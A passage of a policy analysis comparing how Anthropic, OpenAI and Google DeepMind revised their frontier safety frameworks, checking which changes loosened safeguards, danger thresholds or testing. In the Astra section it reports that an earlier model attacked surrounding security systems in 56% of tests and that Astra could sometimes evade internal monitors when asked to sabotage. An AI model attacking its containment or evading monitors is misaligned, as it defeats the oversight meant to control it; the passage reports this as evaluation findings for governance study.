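The requirement loosened most clearly for AI research ability. In 2023, OpenAI had to reduce a model's risk to medium or lower in every category before releasing it, including model autonomy, which covered AI research. Version 2 lists security as the only specific safeguard for a model with High self-improvement capability, so protecting the weights may now be enough for release. OpenAI also redefined High, so this comparison holds only for a model that meets both the old and new definitions.

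The rule for Critical models became stricter in one way and looser in others.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When development must stop | The post-mitigation score stays above high | The model reaches Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| What allows it to continue | Mitigations that bring the score down to high or below | Safeguards that OpenAI specifies and judges sufficient |
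| Exception for safety work | Yes | None stated |
| Evidence of alignment | "dependable evidence" that the model won't start critical-risk tasks unless told to | A general statement that the approach must withstand misalignment |

Version 2 loosens the safeguard, even though its new halt is stricter than the old rule. Under the old rule, good mitigations were enough for work to continue, while version 2 halts development until OpenAI sets a standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, and version 2 did not contain one. Once the standard exists, OpenAI can resume developing a model whose post-mitigation score would still have been critical under the old system.

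### How the Critical rule worked for Astra

The halt rule had its first real use sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights.

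After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. By 18 August, it was running smaller-scale training again but still holding back its largest planned run and many Astra workloads. It had also begun monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was mistaken.

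OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

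Whether this was the halt that version 2 required depends on how the rule is read. OpenAI can argue that the model was only possibly Critical until 1 September, and that the company had specified and tested the necessary safeguards by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the framework as requiring safeguards for internal deployment. On a stricter reading, "halt further development" means stopping all development, including smaller-scale training, until a Critical standard exists. OpenAI set out its new requirements in blog posts and the system card, not in a revised framework. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

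The 2023 rules would have required different evidence. OpenAI would have needed a post-mitigation score of medium or below to release Astra, and its published results do not translate into such a score. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, OpenAI planned to restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The old framework counted such restrictions as a possible mitigation, so Astra might have passed under the old rules too.

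OpenAI did gather evidence on alignment, which the 2023 rule had explicitly required. It gave models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But the OpenAI system card warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A reviewer applying the 2023 rule would have had to decide whether this was "dependable evidence". Version 2 leaves OpenAI to judge more broadly whether the safeguards are sufficient.

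Although a flag in April 2025 could not have predicted Astra, it would have given a reviewer reason to ask OpenAI, while no model depended on the answers, what "halt" covered and who would approve the missing standard.

### A change that raises the bar

Google DeepMind's security levels test whether the question avoids flagging revisions that strengthen a safeguard. Version 1.0 of its framework described several levels of protection against theft of model weights but did not assign one to each dangerous capability. Version 2.0 added a recommended level for each Critical Capability Level. In April 2026, version 3.1 raised the security standard.

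Neither change gives a "yes". Assigning a level makes the expected protection more specific, and raising it increases the protection expected for the same model. The change in version 3.1 would have given a "yes" only if Google DeepMind had also removed a control that the higher level did not replace. Security levels in this framework are only recommendations, but they already were in version 2.0, so that is not a reason to flag the increase.

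### Flags, misses and false alarms

The table applies the question to the changes discussed here. "Correct flag" means that the question flagged a loosening.

| Change | Case that the new text allows and the old one did not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: 30-day log retention | Deleting ASL-3 logs after ten days | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: multi-party controls | Letting one employee act alone on sensitive systems | Correct flag |
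| RSP 2.0: states that target Anthropic | Leaving weights cheap for such a state to steal | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: expected red-teaming hours | None, since the hours were an expectation | False alarm |
| RSP 2.0: example of a patching time | None, since the time was an example | False alarm |
| RSP 2.0: distillation and scaled attacks | Ending the monitoring at ASL-2 | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: internal use | Staff using an ASL-3 model that has not passed red-teaming | Correct flag |
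| RSP 2.0: interim measures | Supplying new customers before ASL-3 safeguards are ready | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: self-copying ability | Using ASL-2 safeguards for a model with early signs of it | Miss |
| RSP 2.2: insiders | Having no defence against staff with access to weights | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: High models | Releasing a model whose protected score is still high | Correct flag |
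| OpenAI version 2: High self-improvement | Relying on security alone | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: Critical models | Developing a model whose protected score is still critical | Correct flag |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 and 3.1: security levels | None | Correctly silent |

The answer is also yes for OpenAI's clause on matching a less careful competitor and for the removal of the ASL lists in version 3.0 of the RSP, though both changes mainly concern when a commitment stops applying.

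The question misses this revision because it holds the threshold fixed. It similarly misses OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework, because removing the category also removed the release ceiling for highly persuasive models. The thresholds question has to catch these revisions.

Both false alarms occur because the question counts less specific wording as a possible weakening. A question limited to protections that the new text plainly reduces would avoid them, but it could also miss the change from 30 days of logs to "any necessary retention", which a developer could defend as equally strict. The false alarms are a smaller problem, since a reviewer can dismiss each one by noticing the words "expect" and "e.g." in the old text.

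## Does it move, blur or drop a danger threshold?

A revision moves, blurs or drops a danger threshold if a model that would have triggered safeguards under the old text might not trigger them under the new one.

A developer can loosen a danger threshold by raising it, making it vaguer or removing it. To show that a threshold was raised or removed, a reader only has to describe a model that the old text covers and the new text doesn't. Vaguer wording is harder to judge because its effect depends on who applies it. It counts as a loosening if the developer could reasonably decide that the new text doesn't cover a model that the old text plainly covered.

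The question flags a changed threshold whichever way it moved, because the direction can be hard to tell. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has had five wordings since October 2024, and it takes some arithmetic to work out which way several of them moved it.

### Five wordings of the AI research threshold

Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.0 of the RSP because it feared that AI systems able to advance AI development could make progress too fast for the company to assess new risks. That version grouped the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic with the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress.

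Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) made them separate thresholds. Automating the researcher's work became AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security. Dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security, a standard meant to stop theft by states. Both thresholds also required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals.

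A model would reach the AI R&D-5 threshold if Anthropic observed or projected a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in one year. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training added a factor of 3. These multiply to about 35-fold a year, so the threshold equals about two years of progress at that rate (35 × 35).

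Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' progress in one but dropped the number. Anthropic now considers the threshold met when it determines that "a model could compress" two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.0 also dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model that can do everything an entry-level researcher does, while the pace of research still depends on senior staff, would have triggered safeguards under version 2.2 but might trigger none under 3.0. A new sabotage threshold covers these models only if people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access.

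Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set out two ways to meet the threshold. Either the company's models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. The staff test is far more demanding than the old AI R&D-4, which concerned one junior job. The pace test now compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, instead of with progress in 2018–2024.

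| Version | What meets the threshold | Baseline for the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Doing an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration | Not a separate level |
| 2.1 | The same abilities, as AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | 2018 to early 2024, about 35-fold a year |
| 3.0 | A model that could fit two years' progress into one | 2018 to 2024, no figure |
| 3.1 | Replacing all research staff, or doubled progress that "could lead" to more acceleration | The rate expected without AI help |
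| 3.4 | Replacing all research staff, or doubled progress that "seems likely to lead" to more | The rate expected without AI help, and the fastest sustained rate seen without it |

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", though it acknowledged some substantive changes to this threshold. The new baseline can move the bar either way. In a footnote, Anthropic gave an illustrative rate of 9-fold a year and explained that doubling it means 81-fold (9 × 9), far below the 1,000-fold of version 2.1. But if a huge expansion of data centres would have produced 50-fold progress without AI help, doubling that rate would mean 2,500-fold. Progress of 1,500-fold with AI help would then meet the threshold under the 2018–2024 baseline but not under version 3.1. The change is therefore a loosening, because it can raise the bar, even if it lowered it in the conditions that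 Anthropic considered likely.

### When doubled progress is not enough

The footnote squares the yearly figure because gains in AI multiply. Two successive 9-fold gains make an 81-fold gain, so fitting two years of such progress into one means reaching 81-fold, not 18-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples are equal distances, an 81-fold gain is exactly twice the distance of a 9-fold gain.

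Suppose AI improved 9-fold a year before AI systems contributed much to research. Without their help, it would now improve only 3-fold a year, perhaps because chips became scarcer or because researchers had already found the easier improvements. With their help, it still improves 9-fold a year, so the overall pace is unchanged.

| Baseline | Yearly gain | Gain needed for a doubling | Does the present 9-fold gain meet it? |
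|---|---|---|---|
| Expected now without AI help | 3-fold | 9-fold | Yes |
| Fastest sustained rate before significant AI help | 9-fold | 81-fold | No |

Version 3.1 counts only the first baseline. The logarithm of 9 is twice the logarithm of 3, so progress has doubled, and the company meets the threshold if further acceleration is at least possible. Version 3.4 requires a doubling against both baselines, so the same company with the same models has not met it.

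Anthropic addressed this case in the changelog, saying it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it judged progress to be dramatically faster than it would be without AI. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. A steady pace might just continue, because other causes of slowing could keep offsetting AI's help.

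Unlike the change in 3.1, this one moves the pace test in only one direction, making it stricter. Any progress that meets the test in 3.4 also meets the one in 3.1, but not vice versa. The change from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" also makes the threshold harder to meet, since Anthropic now has to find further acceleration likely, not just possible.

### Anthropic reaches the threshold, autumn 2026

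Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cutoff date for models covered in Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's documents, Anthropic estimated in that report that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". After reviewing the unredacted text, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 5 November 2026).

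The margin was very small. METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

On the same day, METR published a broader study. AP (2026) summarised it as showing that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the study's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the study and the RSP that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records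 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it gave its own position in a series of stock-market filings. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted an earlier statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

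Version 3.4 governed this decision. Anthropic could rely on forecasts because the policy applies to a doubling that the company will "observe or expect", wording that dates from version 3.1. That wording is reasonable because measured trends lag behind the research that produces them. However, the forecasts are mostly confidential, so readers know that Anthropic expects to meet the threshold but can't check its reasons.

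It is also unclear which model, if any, has crossed the threshold. The day before the second filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the pace test concerns progress across models. But other parts of the RSP still depend on whether an individual model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a significantly redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has. Version 3.0 had tied the threshold to what "a model could" do. Under the later wording, the company can meet the threshold without having a model that clearly triggers the review.

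It is impossible to tell from the public figures whether Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner under version 3.1, but the added baseline could only have delayed it. Suppose the present pace is 1.97 times the fastest past trend. Version 3.1 would then give a doubling if the rate expected without AI were only about 1.5% lower than that trend, on the same logarithmic scale. In August Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. If so, that faster progress can count towards the past rate that AI-assisted progress now has to double.

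Later in the month, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the RSP by proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Legislators would have to choose a measure of speed and a baseline, and the history of this threshold suggests that the baseline would be hard to choose.

### From a self-copying threshold to no checkpoint

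Version 2.0 of the RSP turned the self-copying threshold, which had triggered ASL-3 safeguards, into a checkpoint that did not. The safeguards question missed this change. As Anthropic worded it in version 2.1, a model reaches the checkpoint when it can perform a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" ASL-3 security. It would also publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the full AI research thresholds.

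The thresholds question correctly flags this change, because a model with early signs of self-copying could now stay at ASL-2. The new wording is easier to test, since an evaluator can time an expert on a software task. But Anthropic is no longer obliged to have the safeguards in place when a model meets the new threshold.

Anthropic was unusually frank in explaining that it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the danger, and that it later concluded the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. That conclusion may well be right, since a model that can copy files between servers in a test is far from able to survive people's attempts to shut it down. But the public could not have known in 2023 that the threshold was a placeholder.

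Version 3.0 then removed the checkpoint, and the current version has no replacement. Anthropic notes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research, and the old checkpoint was a threshold of this kind. A reader who compared only versions 2.2 and 3.0 would see the checkpoint disappear but might not realise that it had once been a threshold with safeguards attached.

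### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for models that help people with basic technical training produce known types of weapon, and a higher one for models that help experts develop new types. It rewrote the higher threshold in version 3.3 of its framework, in May 2026. The table compares the old and new text part by part, with Anthropic's words in quotation marks.

| Part of the threshold | Until version 3.2 | Since version 3.3 |
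|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" | "a well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | "significantly help" them make and deploy a weapon | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| How much of the work | Not specified | The whole process, from design to deployment |
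| Standard of comparison | None | One of a few hundred world-leading specialists, in a world with only 2023's best AI |
| Possible harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

The threshold moved in both directions. The required scale of harm fell, because a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 now counts, whereas previously it had to be far worse. The amount of help a model must provide rose. For example, a model that saves an expert team many months on most stages of making the worst kind of weapon, but can't replace the specialist at one stage, would count as significant help under the old text. The new text does not clearly cover it.

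The change therefore loosens the threshold, and flagging it is correct. The new wording may still be better overall, because "significantly help" could describe a good search engine, while an evaluator can at least compare a model's work with a specialist's. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it reasonable to treat replacing scarce experts as the main scenario but worries about considering only that path. His worry applies to this example, since a team might need a great deal of help without needing a substitute for its best scientist.

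An earlier change to these thresholds drew less attention. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, which the thresholds had covered up to version 2.2, and kept only chemical and biological ones. A model that helps a novice make a radiological weapon would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards under version 2.2, but no threshold in version 3.0 mentions this capability. The changelog omits the removal.

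### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI scored models on persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and autonomy. The highest persuasion rating was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version drops the persuasion category and its threshold, so great persuasive ability no longer blocks a release. Readers can spot this change without doing any arithmetic.

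OpenAI now deals with persuasion by setting rules for its models' behavior in its Model Spec, banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigating covert influence campaigns. It also adopted criteria requiring the dangers it tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because influence over public opinion usually builds slowly, societies can respond to it, and researchers struggle to measure how much one message changed anyone's mind.

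The best reply is that the other rules serve a different purpose. A ban on political campaigning governs how customers use a model, and an investigation starts after someone has begun to misuse it. Neither requires OpenAI to hold back a model because it is too persuasive. The Model Spec affects a model before release, but it describes intended behaviour and sets no level of ability at which stronger protection becomes compulsory. The slow-harm argument is also weaker for a model that talks privately with millions of people, because nobody else can see the conversations and respond to them.

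Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion either. It acknowledged the danger in a footnote to version 2.1 and explained that it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make a commitment. That is much the same judgement as OpenAI's, but the question doesn't flag it, because a question about revisions can't detect a threshold that the developer left out from the start.

OpenAI's revision also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical thresholds. The thresholds question flags this for the same reason it flags the change to persuasion.

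### Google DeepMind adds manipulation and redefines its levels

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches this level if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The level covers influence during a conversation, not the effect of a single article or advertisement.

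This weakens the argument that persuasion is unsuitable for a safety framework, though it does not prove that OpenAI was wrong. Google DeepMind's definition avoids part of the measurement problem by limiting the level to particular high-stakes situations, where researchers can run controlled studies. The answer to the thresholds question is "no", because the new level covers a danger the framework had not covered before.

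The same revision reworded existing levels, a change Google DeepMind described as sharpening them. In version 2.0, a model reached the level for help with cyberattacks if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.0, it reaches the level if its help with such attacks is enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Evaluators now have to forecast damage instead of estimating a cost, and the damage depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves.

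The new wording both blurs and loosens the threshold. A model that cuts costs tenfold would have met the old level, but Google DeepMind could now decide that severe harm is unlikely. The company can argue that severe harm is what matters, and that cheaper attacks are harmless if defenders can stop them all. The new wording could also cover a model that the old one left out, such as one that only halves costs but makes a disastrous attack possible. Version 3.1 later added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels, which mainly affects what the company notices early.

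### The defence that a threshold was only corrected

Developers defend these changes by arguing that the old wording failed to describe the danger they had in mind, and rarely claim that less caution is needed. By that argument, Anthropic's July 2026 change to the AI research threshold did not weaken it, because Anthropic had never meant the threshold to cover a steady pace of progress.

The defence is sometimes plainly right. Read literally, the pace test in version 2.1 was one a company could meet by buying an enormous number of chips, even if its AI systems did no research. Version 3.0 made the threshold depend on what a model could do. This loosened the threshold, since it no longer covers that case, but few people would want the old wording back.

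The argument for the July change depends on what the danger is. If it is runaway acceleration, Anthropic has a good case, because new threats appear no faster under a steady pace than they did before. But in the worked example, half the year's progress on a logarithmic scale comes from AI systems, so researchers would rely heavily on work they may not fully understand or be able to check. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. That danger depends on how much of the research AI does, so a steady overall pace does not remove it.

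Mowshowitz argues that a developer should need a much stronger reason to change a rule when a model is about to trigger it, and should sometimes follow a rule it now thinks is mistaken. He also expects developers to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. But he accepts that developers must be able to loosen rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones.

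Anthropic made the July revision when it was close to the threshold, which is the kind of change that worries him. But it publicly explained exactly which case the revision exempted, and four months later it declared the threshold met under the harder-to-meet wording. A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably not have done that. One could still suspect that the revision was meant to delay the declaration, and a reviewer in July could have reduced that suspicion by asking Anthropic to publish its figures against both baselines.

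A corrected threshold can therefore be a weaker one, so a developer's explanation that it was making a correction is no reason not to flag the change. If the developer's stated intention could turn a "yes" into a "no", a screener would have to decide whether to believe the developer before anyone had reviewed the change.

### Flags, misses and false alarms

| Change | Case that the new text allows and the old one did not | Result |
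|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: AI research threshold added | None | Correctly silent |
| RSP 2.0: self-copying threshold | Keeping a model with early signs of the ability at ASL-2 | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: six-fold testing buffer | Letting a model come closer to a threshold before acting | Miss |
| RSP 2.1: AI research threshold split | None at the threshold itself | False alarm |
| RSP 3.0: entry-level researcher | No safeguards for a model that can do the job but has little access | Correct flag |
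| RSP 3.0: pace of progress | No response to a 1,000-fold gain that comes only from more chips | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.0: software checkpoint | No extra testing when a model reaches it | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.0: nuclear and radiological weapons | No safeguards for a model that helps only with these | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.1: new baseline | 1,500-fold progress when 50-fold was expected without AI | Correct flag |
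| RSP 3.3: new types of weapon | Great help to experts that doesn't replace a specialist | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.4: added baseline | AI doubles the unaided rate while the overall pace stays the same | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: persuasion | Releasing a model whose protected score is high | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: nuclear and radiological weapons | Releasing a model whose protected score is high for these alone | Correct flag |
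| Google DeepMind 3.0: manipulation | None | Correctly silent |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: help with cyberattacks | A tenfold cut in costs that the company judges unlikely to cause severe harm | Correct flag |

The false alarm is easy to dismiss because every model that met the combined threshold in version 2.0 would meet at least one of the two levels in 2.1. A reviewer would still want to check that neither level carried weaker security than before, which the safeguards question covers.

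The question missed a change to the distance between a test and a threshold. Version 1.0 of the RSP required a six-fold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Anthropic later replaced that figure with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to fix a precise buffer. The threshold itself did not move, so the question did not flag the change, even though a model could now come closer to the threshold before Anthropic had to act.

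The high share of correct flags is less impressive given how broad the definition of a loosening is. One possible case is enough to count, and almost any rewritten threshold will stop covering some imaginable model. The flags for versions 3.1 and 3.3 are correct even though both revisions also made the thresholds stricter in other cases. A reviewer can infer from a flag for a reworded threshold that the set of covered models has changed, but has to work through cases like the one with 3-fold and 9-fold progress to find out whether the change is large or dangerous.

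## Does it make a dangerous capability likelier to go unnoticed?

The detection question covers changes such as Anthropic's removal of its six-fold testing buffer, which the thresholds question missed.

Four things decide whether testing finds a dangerous ability in time:

- which models the developer tests
- how often it tests them
- how hard the testers try to draw the ability out, which specialists call elicitation
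- how much margin lies between the result that sets off a warning and the level that is dangerous

The answer is "yes" if a change weakens any of these. Elicitation matters because a model's first attempts understate what it can do. It may refuse, or fail at a task that it would manage with better prompts, software tools or extra training (fine-tuning). An attacker would try all three methods. The margin allows for capabilities that testers miss and those the model gains before the next test.

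### Anthropic's tests in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the RSP changed how often Anthropic tests, how it elicits abilities, how much margin it keeps, and what counts as a test result.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest interval | Three months | Six months' worth of improvements made after training |
| Elicitation | Anything the model can do with extra work costing under 1% of its training | Anything realistic attackers could get from it |
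| Margin | A six-fold buffer | Informal forecasts of further improvement |
| Form of the test | Set in advance | A written case that the model is far enough below the threshold |

Anthropic also tests a model thoroughly when the model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested that way. The changelog records no change to that trigger.

Under the 1% rule, testers of a model that cost $100 million to train had to allow for almost $1 million of fine-tuning and other work. The new rule could be stricter for a cheap model, because a determined group might well spend more than 1% of what it cost. It could be looser for an expensive one, because the allowance no longer grows automatically with training costs. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic could decide that no realistic attacker would spend $10 million and allow for far less. Version 2.0 does set a minimum, which includes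 basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

The change to the form of the test could also make a dangerous capability either more or less likely to go unnoticed. In version 1.0, Anthropic counted a model as showing early signs of self-copying if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks. A model that narrowly failed counted as below the threshold, even if the testers had doubts. Version 2.0 rightly requires Anthropic to argue that a model is safely below each threshold and, if it can't, to act as though the model had crossed it. But Anthropic can also dismiss a bad result, for example by deciding that a test was too easy to mean much. It wrote that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

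All four changes are loosenings.

### How far a model can advance between tests

Anthropic's estimates in version 2.1 show how much a longer interval matters. They put yearly progress at 3-fold from improvements after training and 35-fold from all sources. If growth is steady, the gain over part of a year is the yearly factor raised to that fraction. At 35-fold a year, three months gives 35^(1/4), or about 2.4, and doubling the interval to six months squares the gain to 35^(1/2), or about 5.9.

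| Assumed growth | Gain in three months | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year (improvements after training only) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 35-fold a year (all progress) | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Just under 4-fold effective compute, plus improvements after training | 5.3-fold | 6.9-fold |

The last row shows the largest gain the policy allows without a new thorough test. Anthropic tracks improvements made after training by elapsed time, because it has no good measure of them, and tracks effective compute separately. A model can therefore have almost four times the effective compute of the last one tested, plus almost a full interval of later improvements. The combined gain is 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3, with the three-month interval and 4 × 1.7, or about 6.9, with the six-month interval.

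The old six-fold buffer was large enough for the first figure but too small for the second. Anthropic would have needed a bigger buffer to keep the same protection over a longer interval, but it dropped the number in the same revision.

These figures depend on the 3-fold rate, which is an informal estimate, and they measure general progress. A 6.9-fold gain might barely change a model's ability to help with a weapon, or it might give it the one skill it lacked. At the 9-fold yearly rate that Anthropic later used as an illustration, overall progress between tests would be 1.7-fold in three months and 3-fold in six.

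### Whether fewer tests can be better

Anthropic's complaint about rushed tests has merit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rushed test finds a dangerous ability 70% of the time and a thorough one 90%. Two rushed tests in six months would find it 91% of the time if their failures were unrelated. But if both tests leave out the same prompting technique, the second fails whenever the first does, and the figure stays at 70%. Tests by the same people with the same tools probably share many of their failures, so a thorough test could easily have a better chance of finding the ability than two rushed ones.

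A thorough test in June could still find a dangerous ability that a model gained in February, but it can't help in the months between, and the calculation above shows how much can happen in that time. Anthropic's evidence for doubling the interval is also thin. It reported that finishing one round three days late had improved the round's quality, which supports a slightly longer interval better than one twice as long.

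Anthropic could have kept a quick test every three months and added a thorough one every six. In version 2.0, it partly did this by promising routine preliminary assessments and allowing the Responsible Scaling Officer to order a full one at any time. However, the preliminary assessments measure general performance in relevant fields such as coding and science, and a model could improve at a dangerous task without improving much in those fields.

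The missing buffer is the weakest part of the defence. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a company unwilling to delay a release would do better to keep a safety buffer than to rush all its tests beforehand. Likewise, a company that wants to test less often needs more room for error. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the six-fold buffer. It fairly pointed out that nobody could yet calculate the right size, but that uncertainty is normally a reason to choose a larger buffer.

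### Version 2.1 and the next level's tests

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, and to do the same at each later level. This was meant to ensure that the next level's tests were ready before they might be needed. Version 2.0 had already weakened this commitment. In it, Anthropic promised to add ASL-4 thresholds and to check a model against them before deployment, by which time training would be over.

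Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define a full set of tests for "the next level", a change that Anthropic's web note left out. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining tests this way added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and check the model against any higher thresholds at the same time.

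The objection to levels is a good one, since a model might be far ahead in biology and unremarkable at AI research. Version 2.1 did add a higher threshold for weapons, but setting a threshold is different from writing a test for it, and the objection isn't a reason to write the tests later. Anthropic could have promised to write the next test in each area before training a model that reached the current threshold there.

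Defining a test before training matters because a model in training may already have an ability that nobody has a test for. Also, people who write a test after the model exists can see how the model scores before deciding what score is worrying, which makes it harder to choose a strict threshold. Anthropic dropped the promise 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The new text let Anthropic train such a model with no ASL-4 test defined, so the change loosened the framework.

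### OpenAI's rule on fine-tuned models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a demanding standard for elicitation. OpenAI would test both its base models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no protections in place. For biological weapons, that means training a model further in the relevant biology and then measuring how much it can help.

Version 2 has no such general rule. OpenAI now tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It adjusts these tests to the access attackers would have, for instance by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". If the model stays on OpenAI's servers, the company can skip the specially trained versions.

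Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to this change and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

The two texts support the substance of Adler's claim, with the exception for released weights. He was also right to say "quietly". OpenAI didn't mention the loss of the old rule in its announcement or in any of the twelve items in the change log at the end of version 2. The sixth item covers the subject but describes the change as providing "more detail" on elicitation and considering a range of techniques. OpenAI introduced the items as "key changes", so it didn't claim the list was complete, but a reader who relied on it would think the company had only added to its promises on elicitation.

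OpenAI can defend the new rule by arguing that an attacker who can't fine-tune a model gains nothing from what fine-tuning would add. This is reasonable as long as the weights stay secure and customers can't fine-tune the model. Version 2 treats opening fine-tuning to customers as a significant change that may need a new assessment. It covers theft less well, because the tests for a model on OpenAI's servers need not show what a thief could do with the weights.

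A footnote widens the gap. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it later fine-tunes from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. The original finding can support this only if the testers knew roughly how much ability fine-tuning could add.

OpenAI may not have followed the old rule closely. Adler noted in an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, that only OpenAI had promised to test task-specific versions, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. The Decoder, summarising a report by the Financial Times, wrote that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The revision may therefore have changed OpenAI's written policy more than its practice. It still removed a promise that critics could hold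 OpenAI to, as Adler had been doing.

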